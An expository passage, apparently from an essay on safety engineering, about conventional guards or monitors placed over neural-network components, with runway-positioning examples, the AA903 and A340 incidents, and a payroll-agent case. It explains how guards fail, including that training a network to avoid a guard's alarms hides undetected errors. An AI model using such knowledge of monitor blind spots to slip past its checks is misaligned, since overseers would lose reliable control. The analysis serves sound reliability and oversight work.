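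Littlewood and Rushby advise taking the guard's rule from the safety case rather than from the component's detailed specification. On a runway 45 metres wide, an airliner 13 metres from the centreline still has its wheels on the pavement. If the safety case shows that safety depends on staying on the runway, a guard with a 9-metre threshold may be good enough, though the developer would have to justify the looser definition of failure.

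Engineers need to search separately for causes that could make the network and the guard fail together. For example, the software that converts the network's output into a distance may take the runway's dimensions from an airport database, and the guard may use the same database to interpret the radio signal. One wrong entry could then cause errors in both. Engineers could also create a shared cause by training the network to avoid the guard's alarms, since that training would not reduce errors that the guard does not detect.

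Aircraft guidelines already give credit for guards. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that one suggested way to build a level A system, the most critical kind, was to pair a level C main channel with a level A monitor. Level C is the highest level in the draft standard for neural networks, so a network with a conventional guard seems to fit this design. European policy, however, would not relax the requirements for the network itself.

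### False alarms and wrong rules

A guard adds a new kind of failure, since it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose reflections from other aircraft disturb the radio signal and cause a false alarm on 1 landing in 500. The fleet would have about four false alarms a week. If the network fails on 1 landing in 1,000, two thirds of all alarms would be false, and pilots might start to ignore them.

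The harm a guard can cause depends on the action it takes. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, when a monitoring system on an Airbus A300 treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of bad data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so proving that the program matched its specification would not have helped.

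Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers had a fault and could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. They would have preferred a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. Such a monitor could have given a warning much earlier in the flight and would probably have caused few false alarms.

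In both incidents, the fault was in the guard's rule or in what other computers did with its output. Reviewers who estimate the chance that a guard is perfect therefore have to consider separately how well its rule identifies real danger. That varies between situations, so it is a failure rate rather than a chance of perfection.

### Tasks without a simple guard

The runway guard needs a second source of position that is accurate enough to check the network's estimate. Radio beams provide one at some airports, but those airports have the least need of a camera system. The guard cannot work at small airfields without the beams, where the network would be most useful. Satellite positioning might replace the radio signal, but it could also make the network unnecessary.

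Other tasks have no safe state. A reactor can shut down and an airliner can usually abandon a landing, but an aircraft in flight cannot switch off its flight controls, so a guard has to hand over to something else that can fly the aircraft. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood extend the result to controllers that run continuously. Their second channel contains only the critical computations, and they analyse it to show that it will always finish on time. The aircraft can still be lost even if both channels meet the deadline, because the engineers may have set it too late for stable flight.

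For many uses of language models, checking an answer takes nearly as much understanding as producing it. A guard for an AI agent that runs a payroll could block any payment above $5,000 or to an account that does not belong to an employee. Reviewers could read these two rules in a minute, and the rules would prevent some of the worst losses, but they would not stop the agent from underpaying a nurse by $200. To catch that error, the guard would have to calculate her pay itself from her hours, her contract and last month's correction, which would make it as hard to review as a payroll program.

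Developers can use a second neural network as the guard when no simple rule will do, but nobody could read that network or plausibly call it perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication no longer applies. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, and a reviewer's doubts about even an almost perfect guard like this can still be connected with doubts about the main channel. A network that guards another may well prevent many failures, but to find out, testers would have to count how often both networks fail together, as with the two runway networks.
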